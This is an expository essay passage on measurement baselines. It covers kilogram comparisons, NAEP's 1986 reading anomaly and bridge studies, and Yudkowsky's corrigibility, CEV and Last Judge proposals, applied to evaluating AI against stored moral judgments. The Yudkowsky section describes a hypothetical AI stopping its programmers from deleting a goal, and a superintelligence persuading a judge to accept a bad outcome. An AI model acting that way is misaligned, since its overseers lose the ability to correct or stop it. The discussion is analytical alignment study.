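The laboratories with the smallest uncertainties in 2019 and 2021 were NRC, which uses a Kibble balance, and PTB in Germany, which uses silicon spheres. They disagreed in both rounds. The table gives their differences from the old scale in micrograms and the normalised error. A normalised error above 1 means that the stated uncertainties do not explain the gap.

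| Round | NRC | PTB | Gap | Combined expanded uncertainty | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −3.4 | −39.9 | 36.5 | 34.8 | 1.05 |
| 2021 | +3.8 | −46.3 | 50.1 | 36.2 | 1.39 |
| 2024 | +9.5 | −18.5 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 0.77 |

For 2021, the standard uncertainties were 11.2 µg for NRC and 14.2 µg for PTB. Doubling them gives 22.4 µg and 28.4 µg. If the two laboratories' errors are independent, these combine to √(22.4² + 28.4²) = 36.2 µg. The gap of 50.1 µg is 1.39 times this combined uncertainty.

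The results as a whole passed the consistency test in every round, despite the values above 1 in 2019 and 2021. The test divides each laboratory's distance from the reference value by that laboratory's uncertainty, squares the result, and adds up the squares. In 2021 the total was 8.9, below the limit of 15.5. Several less precise laboratories were close to the reference value relative to their large uncertainties, so they added little to the total while raising the limit. The disagreement between NRC and PTB was not enough to push the total over the limit.

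The same two laboratories together accounted for 71% of the weighting in the 2021 result, so the reference value lay between two measurements that contradicted each other. BIPM's report on that round called this "problematic".

The comparisons could not show where the error lay, so the task group discussed what to do if the disagreement persisted. It could increase the stated uncertainties, or let laboratories issue their own kilograms with a correction towards the average. Nobody found either option very satisfactory, according to the minutes (CCM, 2022). Richard Green of NRC proposed that outside experts examine the details of the experiments.

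PTB then reviewed every step of its method and found a mistake. It measures the oxide on its spheres from the X-rays they give off. Its software sometimes subtracted too much background, which made the oxide layer seem too light. Correcting this added about 14 µg to the mass of the surface layers. Without the correction, the normalised error in 2024 would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.77. Old data indicated that the same mistake had affected PTB's results in 2019 and 2021.

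This is good evidence that independent laboratories can expose mistakes that no single one would notice. It took a long time, though, since the gap was already about 41 µg in the 2017 data. Laboratories also have much more reason to search for errors when their results stand out than when they are close to the average, so results may converge even if the average is wrong. PTB's correction is fairly convincing because it had a specific physical cause, and NRC's results did not move towards the average. But some discrepancies remain. In 2024, PTB and BIPM still differed by 11.5 µg on the mass difference between PTB's two travelling weights, and PTB has not found out why.

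CCM's rules also set conditions for ending the averaging. At least five experiments must be consistent with the reference value and have uncertainties of at most 40 µg, and three of them must have uncertainties of at most 20 µg. The experiments must include both methods, the results must stay consistent over two rounds, and the consensus value must be within 5 µg of the latest reference value. CCM's *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025) describes the next round, planned for 2027, as likely to allow the averaging to end if agreement continues. The outcome may be close, because only NRC, PTB and NIST had uncertainties below 20 µg, and NRC's 2024 result narrowly failed the usual test of agreement. It was 20.2 µg from the reference value, with an expanded uncertainty of 19.8 µg.

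### Slow corrections

The definition determines what a kilogram is, so if the old standards and the Planck constant disagree, the Planck constant takes precedence. The old standards provide a baseline for comparing one round of measurements with the next, and using separate laboratories makes it possible to find mistakes in the experiments. The committee decides how quickly the official value changes to reflect the measurements.

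CCM made the official value follow the reference value slowly, for stability. The reference value was already −18.8 µg in 2019, but the official value moved to −2 µg in 2021, −7 µg in 2023 and −12 µg in 2026. Suppose the laboratories discovered a common error and every later reference value shifted by 30 µg. The three-round average would take three rounds to reflect the full shift. With the 5 µg limit it would take six, which at one round every three years puts 15 years between the first adjustment and the last. CCM could speed this up, since the rule calls for a limit only "if necessary".

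The delay also has a benefit, because some of the measurements behind a correction may be wrong. The 2026 average still included PTB's uncorrected results from 2019 and 2021. PTB had 34% of the weight in 2019 and 27% in 2021, so adding 14 µg to its results would have changed those reference values to about −14.0 and −11.4 µg. The average of the three rounds would then have been −12.0 µg, the same value that the limit produced. The match was luck, since CCM chose the limit years before anyone knew of the error.

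The limit was also tolerable. According to the 2022 minutes, the best uncertainty that laboratories offered their customers was about 50 µg, so hardly anyone would notice if the official value was a few micrograms off for several years. Correcting a moral error slowly could do far more harm. If a stored answer lets a system ignore the pain of some group of patients, every round of delay prolongs the harm to them. This matters for any similar limit on changes to a set of test cases.

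### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging the laboratories' results reduces errors that differ between them, but not an error they all make. In the silicon method, an obvious possible source of shared error is the spacing of the atoms in the enriched crystals. Only the Italian laboratory INRIM has measured it, and only once, and both PTB and the Japanese laboratory NMIJ rely on the result. The number of atoms depends on the cube of the spacing, so an error of 5 parts per billion in the spacing would shift both laboratories' kilograms by about 15 µg in the same direction. Comparing the two kilograms would not reveal this error. PTB and INRIM are now preparing to measure the spacing again.

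The laboratory in Chinese Taipei depends on others even more. It measured only the surface of its sphere and took the volume, the atomic spacing and the other properties from PTB. Its result did not count towards the reference value, but for a different reason: Chinese Taipei is not a full member of BIPM. Counting it as a third independent result in support of the silicon method would have overestimated the evidence.

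Kibble balances provide a check because they do not use the spacing. In the 2024 data, the weighted mean is about −19 µg for PTB and NMIJ and about −7 µg for the seven laboratories with electrical balances. The gap of about 13 µg has a standard uncertainty of about 14 µg, so there is no clear sign of a shared error in either method, though the data could not rule out an error of 10 or 20 µg.

A hybrid anchor that relied on several deliberations would need a similar check. If ten panels in ten countries planned to use the same AI model to summarise the arguments, at least some would have to work without it, and the organisers would have to report the two groups' results separately before averaging them.

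## The American reading test of 1986: had the pupils changed or the test?

School tests that run for decades also need a stable baseline. Theirs consists of questions, so it is closer to a set of moral judgments than a metal cylinder is. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils for the US government since 1969, and its reading results go back to 1971. In 1986 the reading scores fell so sharply that the people running the test did not believe them. They had changed several things about the test since 1984, so they gave the old and new versions to pupils in the same year to find out whether the changes had caused the drop.

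### Anchor items and a common scale

If every question on a test is new, a lower score may mean weaker pupils or harder questions. Testers therefore repeat some questions unchanged, called anchor items, to link each test to the one before. After the first reading assessment, NAEP published about half of the questions and kept the others secret for later use (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). An AI developer keeps held-out cases for the same reason.

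NAEP at first reported only the percentage of pupils who answered each question correctly. Hundreds of percentages were hard to summarise, and averages from different years covered different questions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which took over the test in 1983, introduced a single scale based on item response theory, a statistical model that places pupils' ability and questions' difficulty on the same line. If lucky guesses are ignored, a question's difficulty is the ability at which a pupil has an even chance of getting it right.

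If the model fits, a question has the same difficulty whoever takes the test, apart from the choice of zero and unit. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a textbook chapter, calls this property parameter invariance. Two tests that testers analyse separately therefore produce two scales that differ like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the anchor items supply the conversion. The simplest way to find it is the mean-sigma method:

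θ_old = A × θ_new + B

A = σ_old / σ_new

B = μ_old − A × μ_new

Here θ is ability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the anchor items' difficulties on each scale.

Suppose three anchor items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the new scale and −0.7, 0.5 and 1.7 on the old one. They are spread 1.2 times as widely on the old scale, so A = 1.2. Their mean is 0 on the new scale and 0.5 on the old, so B = 0.5. A group of pupils averaging 0.3 on the new scale would average 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.86 on the old one. If an earlier group averaged 0.80, reading has improved by 0.06 on the old scale.

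The method has a small bias, which depends partly on how many anchor items there are and how well testers have estimated their difficulty. In a simulation reported in *On mean-sigma estimators and bias*, this bias was modest compared with random error. An anchor item that has changed can cause a much larger error.

### The fall of 1986

About 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 took the 1986 assessment. Reading scores dropped steeply among the 9- and 17-year-olds, while the 13-year-olds improved slightly. NAEP delayed releasing the results and looked for an explanation.

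Some evidence suggested that the pupils' reading had not really declined. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that their scores in other subjects looked normal, and that test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall in their own reading tests. But Chester Finn, the government's head of educational research, thought something might have gone wrong "in reading, not the test".

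The government appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real. She pointed to changes in teaching, such as the shift away from phonics, which may have hurt weaker 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast. The majority blamed the test, according to Rothman (1988) in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Pupils took it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had to answer more questions about their background. The panel thought this might have hurt weaker readers especially, since the gap between high and low scorers had also widened.

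The majority also suspected that the 1984 scores were too high. New graduation requirements may have driven more weak students out of school for a while, which would have raised the average score of the 17-year-olds who remained. In that case, the average would have risen because a different group took the test, not because the test or anyone's reading had changed.

ETS had also planned a new definition of age eligibility, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the year, and four subjects in one assessment (Messick, 1985, *The 1986 NAEP Design*). Some pupils had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not estimate the effect of the design changes from the existing data because different pupils had taken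 different tests.

### Both versions in the same year

A bridge study gives the old and new versions of a test to comparable groups at the same time. It assigns the versions at random, so the groups should have about the same average ability, and a large difference in their scores must come from the test. NAEP staff form such groups by stacking different booklets in rotation and handing them out from the top of the pile, so pupils in the same room take different ones. This works because NAEP needs no score for any individual pupil. *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts* (2026) explains that international tests such as PISA, which compares 15-year-olds across countries, also report results only for groups.

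In 1988, NAEP gave pupils both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the reading test. The following invented scores show how the comparison works:

| Version | Pupils of 1984 | Pupils of 1986 | Pupils of 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 version | 290 | not given | 289 |
| 1986 version | not given | 280 | 281 |

The original results showed a fall of 10 points. In 1988, comparable pupils scored 8 points lower on the 1986 version of the test than on the 1984 version. If the new version had the same effect in 1986, it explains 8 of the 10 points, and only the other 2 can be attributed to a change in the pupils.

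The groups must be large enough to measure such differences. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 40 and each group has 2,000 pupils, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 40 × √(2/2,000), or about 1.3 points. In practice the error would be larger, because pupils in the same school resemble each other.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) gives the full analysis of the 1988 study. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, Zwick and colleagues concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably arose because ETS asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The recovery makes it unlikely that new teaching methods had a lasting effect. The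 small decline remained unexplained, and NAEP again left the 1986 results out of its trend report.

Keeping the wording of the repeated questions the same was not enough to keep the measure constant. Zwick (1992) attributes the drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions. The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure", and recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after two consecutive assessments.

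By the time of the 1988 study, NAEP had already split its programme into a main test, which could change as teaching changed, and a long-term trend test, which kept the old booklets and procedures. Their results sometimes differ. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen compared the 1996 science scores of boys and girls at the 90th percentile of each group. Relative to the spread of all scores, boys aged 13 led by 0.42 on the trend test, while boys in eighth grade led by 0.17 on the main test. The trend test's greater use of multiple-choice questions may partly explain the difference.

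Bridge studies have since become a normal part of changing NAEP. In 2004 the trend test got new rules for pupils who need special arrangements, among other changes. About 14,000 pupils per subject took the old version, 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 took the new mathematics test, according to *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress*, a report by the US agency for education statistics (NCES). Results on the old and new versions differed by only a few points.

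When NAEP moved from paper to computers in 2017, NCES put the digital results on the paper scale and then compared the two versions state by state. Johns Hopkins Institute for Education Policy's *The 2017 NAEP Results* (2018) reports 21 statistically significant differences, affecting 19 states. Some may be due to chance, given the number of comparisons, but a link between two versions of a test that is accurate nationally can still be wrong for some states.

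### When one question changes

A bridge study compares whole tests, but a single anchor item can also become easier or harder relative to the others. Testers call this item parameter drift. NAEP used a question about acid rain in its science tests of 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier over that time, probably because acid rain was in the news, so pupils could answer it without knowing more science in general.

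Drift like this would distort the mean-sigma example above. If news coverage lowered the third question's difficulty on the new scale from 1 to 0.7, A would rise to 1.40 and B to 0.64. The same group of pupils would score 1.06 instead of 0.86 on the old scale, so its apparent improvement would be 0.26 instead of 0.06. Something similar may have happened in Florida, where the share of third-graders who passed the state reading test rose and then dropped. Buros, a testing centre that reviewed the case, thought the use of anchor items in 2006 was the most likely cause.

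To detect drift, testers compare pupils of equal overall ability in different years. If those in the later year do better on one question, that question has become easier relative to the rest, and its difficulty estimate will have moved away from the line that fits the other anchor items. NAEP excludes a question from the trend if it has drifted a lot, is very difficult or fits the model badly. A milder option is to estimate the question's difficulty separately for each year, so that it still counts towards each year's scores but no longer links them. NCES's *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005) shows two questions for 9-year-olds that behaved differently in 1996 and 1999, and the separate curves that ETS fitted for each year.

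But real learning can look the same as drift. Suppose a test has ten anchor questions, and schools begin to teach the skill that four of them require. The share of correct answers rises by 10 percentage points on those four and stays the same on the other six, for an average gain of 4 points. A tester who drops every question whose results changed is left with six questions and no gain. The statistics show only that results on the four questions changed relative to the other six. Whether that is learning or drift depends on what the test is supposed to measure and why the answers changed.

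The statistician Harvey Goldstein concluded from this problem that testers should stop measuring absolute trends. When some questions become easier and others harder, he argued, it is more useful to ask whether the gap between two groups, such as boys and girls, has narrowed. NAEP kept measuring absolute trends, but it dropped science from the trend test after 1999 because the questions were badly out of date and nobody knew how to replace them with comparable ones.

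Keeping the old questions can hide progress too. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) warns that a test may miss improvement if its definition of the subject no longer matches what schools teach. The trend test is still in use, and LA School Report puts the latest average reading score for 9-year-olds 10 points above the 1971 average, on a 500-point scale. *Learning About Reading Assessment* (2026), from the Center for Assessment, reports that average reading scores on the main test have barely changed for 35 years. It also argues that current tests don't reflect how children learn to read. If that is right, the flat scores are weak evidence that children's reading has stayed the same.

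### A bridge study for moral judgments

A developer could use the same design when it changes how it collects human judgments. Suppose 70% of a panel in 2026 think an AI assistant should report a user's tax fraud. Ten years later, the developer recruits 2,000 people in the same way and randomly splits them in half. One half answers the original questionnaire, and 68% say yes. The other half discusses the question for a weekend before answering, and 50% say yes. The standard error of the difference between the halves is about 2 points, so the 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The new procedure therefore accounts for 18 points of the 20-point drop since 2026, and a change in the people accounts for at most a few.

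For this to work, the developer has to keep everything about the original survey the same, including the instructions, the order of the cases and the time allowed, since the NAEP questions of 1984 gave different results in a new setting. It also has to recruit from comparable populations. If people who distrust AI have stopped volunteering, the panel's judgments can change without anyone changing their mind, much as students dropping out may have raised the reading scores of 1984.

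Part of this is easier with AI models, because a developer can keep an old model and give it a new set of cases, whereas nobody could bring back the pupils of 1984 to take the 1986 test. The developer doesn't need random groups either, because each test can start with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the other test. Suppose the old model gives the panel's answer on 96% of the old cases and 90% of the new ones, and its successor does so on 95% and 80%. Since the old model hasn't changed, its drop of 6 points reflects the change of test. The successor drops by 15 points, 9 more than the change of test explains. It may have changed in a way that the old cases don't cover, or the old cases may have leaked into its training.

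The developer can't tell from these numbers whether a change is an improvement. In the reading study, the effect of the new version was an error to subtract. The bridge study puts the effect of a weekend's discussion at 18 points, but that effect may be an error, if the loudest speakers wore the others down, or it may be what the discussion was for.

Reading tests avoid this problem because people broadly agree on what it means to read better, whereas there is no agreed scale of moral ability. A developer could still apply item response theory to the panel's cases and get a score for every model, but the scores would measure agreement with the panel. A single score can also hide opposite changes, even in reading. Education Week (1990) reported that American 17-year-olds read better on average in 1988 than in 1971, yet the share who read at an advanced level fell from 7% to 4.8%.

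Drift is harder to deal with as well. Suppose that in a stored case from 1960, a bank refuses a married woman a loan unless her husband signs for it, and the panel approves of the refusal. Later panels object, while their answers about theft and perjury stay the same. Statistically, this case looks just like the acid rain question. If the keepers removed every case whose answers changed, they would keep only cases on which opinion had not changed, so any rule for removing cases has to consider why the answers changed.

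Goldstein's approach needs no common scale, so it may carry over better. A developer could present the same medical case twice, changing only the patient's nationality, and check whether a successor's two verdicts differ more than its predecessor's did. That would detect some kinds of value drift even if the stored answers were out of date. But someone still has to decide that nationality should make no difference, and people disagree about whether other characteristics, such as age, should.

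## Yudkowsky's Last Judge: a human veto on the output of a procedure

A bridge study can show how much of a change in people's answers comes from a new procedure, but someone still has to decide whether the change is an improvement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered leaving that decision to one person, called the Last Judge. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and predict the world that would result. The Last Judge would look at the prediction and approve or veto it before the AI acted.

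Nobody has built any part of this scheme. It developed from Yudkowsky's earlier work, at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on making an AI that lets people correct its goals.

### Goals as hypotheses

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gives the example of an AI with three goals whose programmers want to delete the third. The AI expects its future self to fulfil all three of its present goals if it stops the programmers, but only two if it lets them go ahead, so it stops them.

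The remedy in the 2001 text is external reference semantics. The AI treats its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which Yudkowsky calls Friendliness, and treats the programmers' statements as evidence about it. This AI gains nothing by editing its own description of Friendliness or by manipulating the programmers into praising it, just as holding a match to a thermometer doesn't warm the room.

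Suppose the AI thinks that some action, X, is probably Friendly. Yudkowsky imagines 100,000 possible worlds and divides them up with invented numbers:

| | Programmers say X is Friendly | Programmers say it isn't | Programmers say nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

Before the programmers say anything, the probability that X is Friendly is 90%. If they say "X is Friendly", only the 72,100 worlds in the first column remain possible, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86%. If they say it isn't, the probability that X is not Friendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. Silence also raises the probability that X is Friendly, to 95.24%, because the programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

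The approval is strong evidence because the AI expects the programmers to approve a bad action only 1% of the time (100 worlds out of 10,000). If it expected them to approve half of all bad actions, the same approval would raise the probability only to 93.5% (72,000 / 77,000).

Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of fitting a correct description. An AI that cut itself off from the programmers would lose the chance to raise that probability.

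But the AI first learns that its programmers are reliable from the programmers themselves, and unreliable programmers would tell it the same thing. If the AI later reads about human nature and concludes that there is a 0.2% chance that bias distorted everything they told it, no assurance from them can raise its confidence above 99.8%. Yudkowsky thinks this circularity is harmless if the programmers are in fact reliable, because the AI can check whether about 95 of every 100 statements they call 95% certain turn out to be true. This check works for statements about the world but not for moral statements, which can't be compared with any later result.

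### The reasons behind a judgment

Statements about single actions don't cover new situations, and some of them will be wrong. In the next step in the 2001 text, shaper/anchor semantics, the AI learns both the programmers' judgments and their causes. A shaper is one of these causes, such as a principle or a habit of thought, and it produces goals or changes other shapers.

An AI that learns the causes of its programmers' judgments can correct their mistakes. If a programmer calls something right because of a sound principle and a false belief, the AI can keep the principle, replace the belief and reach a different verdict. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wants an AI to give less weight to people whose surnames start with P, claiming that they are responsible for 90% of mime performances. The argument relies on a widely shared shaper, the expectation that anyone treated differently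 must differ from others in some relevant way. The claim about mime is false, so an AI that had learned the shaper could reject the discrimination without being told to.

"Anchor" is used narrowly here, for an item among the AI's goals or principles "whose causal antecedents are not fully known". The programmers create an anchor when they say that something is wrong but aren't sure they can give all their reasons. The AI looks for those reasons by questioning the programmers or reasoning about how people think. The anchor of 2001 is therefore a pointer to reasons the AI has yet to find, not a stored artefact.

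The older idea is still useful for stored judgments. If the programmers defend a prohibition with a bad argument, an AI that treats the prohibition as an anchor won't drop it when the argument fails, because the programmers may have a good reason they couldn't put into words. The keepers of a stored set could follow the same rule and not delete a verdict just because the reason recorded with it turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky cautions that the AI has to look for the reasons people actually had, because otherwise any clever argument for the same conclusion would be enough.

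### What humanity would want

By 2004, Yudkowsky had widened the source of the evidence from a few programmers to all living people. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B.

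To extrapolate a volition, the AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It also has to model how they would influence each other as they matured together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The AI would conclude that Fred's volition does not include the killing, even though Fred would dispute that conclusion today.

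"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing something about. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI is supposed to shut down safely rather than guess.

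Two days after first writing this, Yudkowsky decided that some of these rules should not be permanent and perhaps should not even be part of the starting design. CEV became an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main purpose is to work out what procedure people would want instead. It can then rewrite itself or be replaced by something else, such as a constitution or a legislature. The programmers therefore only need a procedure good enough to find a better one. But anyone checking the scheme learns little from testing the first version unless the test also covers what its replacements would do.

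For the same reason, the starting procedure pools everyone's wishes instead of giving each person control over their own life. People acting together could later choose individual control, but if they began with it, nobody could change the rules for everyone, and any mistake in those rules would last forever.

Yudkowsky refused to give the AI a fixed list of principles, mainly because there would be no way to correct a principle that turned out to be wrong. A list would also be incomplete. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that respected only ten of them might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. He also argued that programmers have no special right to decide for everyone else. To test this last point, he asked what advice to give al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He and they would reject each other's values, but each side could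 advise the other to distrust its present views and consult wiser versions of everybody.

CEV guarantees no one's rights. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they could exclude the other 20%, or let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility, but the only protection he would accept was an off switch. He would not write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, predicting that in a list of ten rights "I would get at least three Wrong".

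### One person and one bit

The programmers would give the switch to someone they had chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The AI would show this Last Judge the predicted outcome, and the judge would return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Neither the judge nor the programmers could ask for changes: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After a 1, the AI would start irrevocably.

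Yudkowsky was not sure the scheme needed a judge. He expected a future theory of AI safety to settle how to verify the system, and warned that a Last Judge would be hard to set up safely. He also raised a basic objection by asking, "should the past have a veto over the future?"

A judge from 1800 who was shown the America of 2000 might well have returned a 0. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but others would have been appalled that federal law had imposed abolition on every state. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to them. Films and music videos would have bewildered everybody.

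The opposite policy is to let the procedure run without looking at the outcome. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky helped to write, illustrates the dangers of both policies with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they look, they may reject the outcome because nobody dies gloriously in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a design fault that leads the AI to turn their world into paperclips.

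Yudkowsky claims that something about the future is guaranteed to horrify people today, because things will get better. A few comparisons between past centuries can't establish a guarantee. But even if good futures horrify people often rather than always, horror is weak evidence of whether a future is good or bad, because bad futures horrify people too. Programmers' approval is similarly weak evidence about an action if they approve good and bad actions alike.

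Suppose 90 out of 100 possible outcomes are good. A judge who is easily shocked rejects all 10 bad outcomes and half of the good ones. Only 10 of those 55 rejections (18%) are justified, and 45 good outcomes are lost. A calmer judge rejects 8 of the bad outcomes and 5 of the good ones. Most of those rejections are justified, but 2 of the 87 outcomes this judge approves are disasters.

If stopping does no harm, the easily shocked judge is the better choice. Yudkowsky leans this way because he holds that a refusal before the launch leaves humanity no worse off. This assumes that no one else is about to launch something worse.

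### How much the judge can convey

The programmers learn from a 0 that something is wrong, but not what. The judge may have seen the end of private property or the end of the human species. Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off after a 0, so that no other information gets out.

The secrecy limits the programmers' power. If they could submit one procedure after another until the judge accepted, they would be choosing among outcomes. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, and he thought anyone who needed more was incompetent. Three tries would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while sixteen would give them 4 bits.

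Repeated tries also make a mistaken approval more likely. Suppose one candidate procedure in ten is good, and the judge accepts every good one but mistakenly accepts 10% of the bad ones. With a single try, the chance of launching a bad procedure is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the programmers keep trying until the judge accepts one, that chance rises to 22% with up to three tries and 42% with up to ten. Arbital similarly warns that when a project needs a dozen attempts, the one that finally passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

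A stored set of 500 cases gives its keepers far more information than a Last Judge does, because they can see which answers changed and look for the cause. They can also misuse it more easily, by adjusting the procedure until every mismatch disappears. Limits on the number of attempts and on who sees the detailed results would make sense for a stored set too.

### Horror at progress and horror at error

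In *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) proposes a way to tell whether people's horror at an AI's plans is justified. In an imagined conversation, a programmer tells an AI that if its makers are horrified by its plans and would still object after becoming more intelligent, the AI has probably made a mistake. But selfish programmers who had hoped to rule the world might be horrified by an altruistic AI and change their minds as they grew wiser, and in that case the AI would be right to continue.

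Using this test on a Last Judge requires someone to predict what a wiser judge would think. That prediction is an extrapolation, so the judge would need the procedure under examination to find out whether to trust it. If the AI has a mistaken idea of wisdom, the judge can't rely on its forecast that they would come to agree.

Other advice in the message is easier to apply. While the AI is less capable than its programmers, it should lean towards accepting their objections, since wrongly giving in is probably reversible and wrongly overriding them is not. It should also be suspicious if they contradict their earlier statements about how to recognise a mistake. A Last Judge could apply this by writing down, before seeing any outcome, which ones would count as failure. BIPM similarly requires laboratories to agree on the calculation before they measure.

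A list like this would catch human extinction and might prevent a veto over strange clothes. But many people in 1800 would have put interracial marriage on it. It would also bring back the fixed principles that Yudkowsky rejected, though they could do less harm as grounds for stopping an AI than as its goals.

Some outcomes would be hard to judge even with a list. Yudkowsky pointed out that a baby has no wish to become an ordinary adult, since that plan comes only from its parents and its genes. A future society that respected babies' own wishes might turn them into completely different kinds of minds. The judge would see grieving parents, read the society's sophisticated moral arguments, and have to decide whether this was a reason to stop. Yudkowsky did not expect this future but doubted he could answer ten such questions correctly.

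People would accept some surprising conclusions as soon as someone explained them, but others would make sense only after long education, and some might never make sense to anyone alive today. Educating the judge is risky because a superintelligence that can teach people to appreciate a good future can probably also talk them into accepting a bad one. Arbital also warns that the simulated future could contain material that takes over the mind of anyone who looks at it. After years of lessons, the judge might no longer hold the values the programmers wanted to consult.

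### Who chooses the judge

The 2004 proposal describes the kind of person the judge should be but gives no method for choosing one. Programmers who know how each candidate would react can control the verdict by choosing the judge. Al-Qaeda programmers could appoint someone certain to reject any future full of atheists, and Yudkowsky wanted them to set up many safeguards against the temptation to do so. A judge so tolerant that nothing shocks them is unlikely to veto progress but may also let a disaster through.

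A panel would depend less on one person's character, but its decisions would depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose twelve judges must all approve, and each independently rejects a good outcome 10% of the time. A good outcome then passes 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If a majority is enough, good outcomes nearly always pass, but a bad outcome also passes if most of the panel fails to recognise it as bad.

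Arbital describes an alternative in which nobody looks at the outcome. The AI extrapolates the wishes of all living people, then those of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. It uses the second result only to approve or reject the first. If the first is rejected, the AI repeats that extrapolation without the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes go against that version too, the AI shuts down.

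This removes the temptation to meddle after seeing the result, and if the extrapolation works, culture shock can't block progress. But the AI uses the same kind of extrapolation for the proposal and the vote, so an error in the method could corrupt both. The kilogram laboratories had the same weakness when two of them relied on one measurement of atomic spacing. An ordinary human judge, or a mind preserved from an earlier time, would at least be a separate source of evidence. The vote would also give developers and their funders a veto that other people lack.

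### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that the choice of procedure is no less pressing when a judge can veto a bad one. He warns that an AI could work exactly as designed but pursue an aim its makers misunderstood, with results far worse than extinction.

The switch may fail because it was built badly, or reckless people may remove it if they are convinced that their procedure is correct. Sensible people may also disable it. Suppose the judge keeps returning 0, the team suspects a malfunction, and a rival is about to launch an AI that everyone knows to be terrible. Because stopping could let the rival launch first, the team might reasonably go ahead with a procedure in which nobody has found a flaw, and still be wrong.

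Much of the argument concerns a different kind of judge, an extrapolated version of a person. Cederborg imagines designers who try to extrapolate a man named Steve but start from a false assumption about what a human mind is. The resulting mind resembles Steve and knows it isn't human. It sees that the AI's aim is bad but feels so uneasy about overruling humans that it approves the launch. The real Steve doesn't object either, because he never understood the problem.

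Designers might require the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced it, which seems sensible but could make this worse. If that method and the AI's own procedure share a hidden flaw, any version of the judge that noticed the flaw would disapprove and be rejected, leaving the designers with a judge who can't see it.

Cederborg does not oppose having a switch, which he compares to a seatbelt or brakes. A seatbelt is dangerous to a driver who believes it makes crashes harmless. Brakes may prevent every crash while the car is driven to a place where something worse happens. Similarly, a judge who catches technical faults could help a team reach a badly chosen aim that it would otherwise miss.

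The argument about Steve is weak when applied to the judge Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, who was to be a living person. But someone could remove or override the switch whoever the judge is, and that risk is enough to support Cederborg's conclusion that people still need to study the procedure itself.

Yudkowsky has conceded a related argument of Cederborg's, about a bargaining scheme that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for settling conflicts between moral theories. CEV could use it to settle conflicts between people. Representatives of everyone's wishes negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a person chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, a breakdown in the talks is worth

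0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

They would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand all the world's resources in return for not torturing anyone. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point for negotiations. A living judge who saw the resulting world would very likely return a 0. The programmers could not tell from that 0 that the fault lay in their rule for failed negotiations, as Cederborg found by studying the rule.

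## Preserved minds as judges: the scheme in "AGI and Lock-in"

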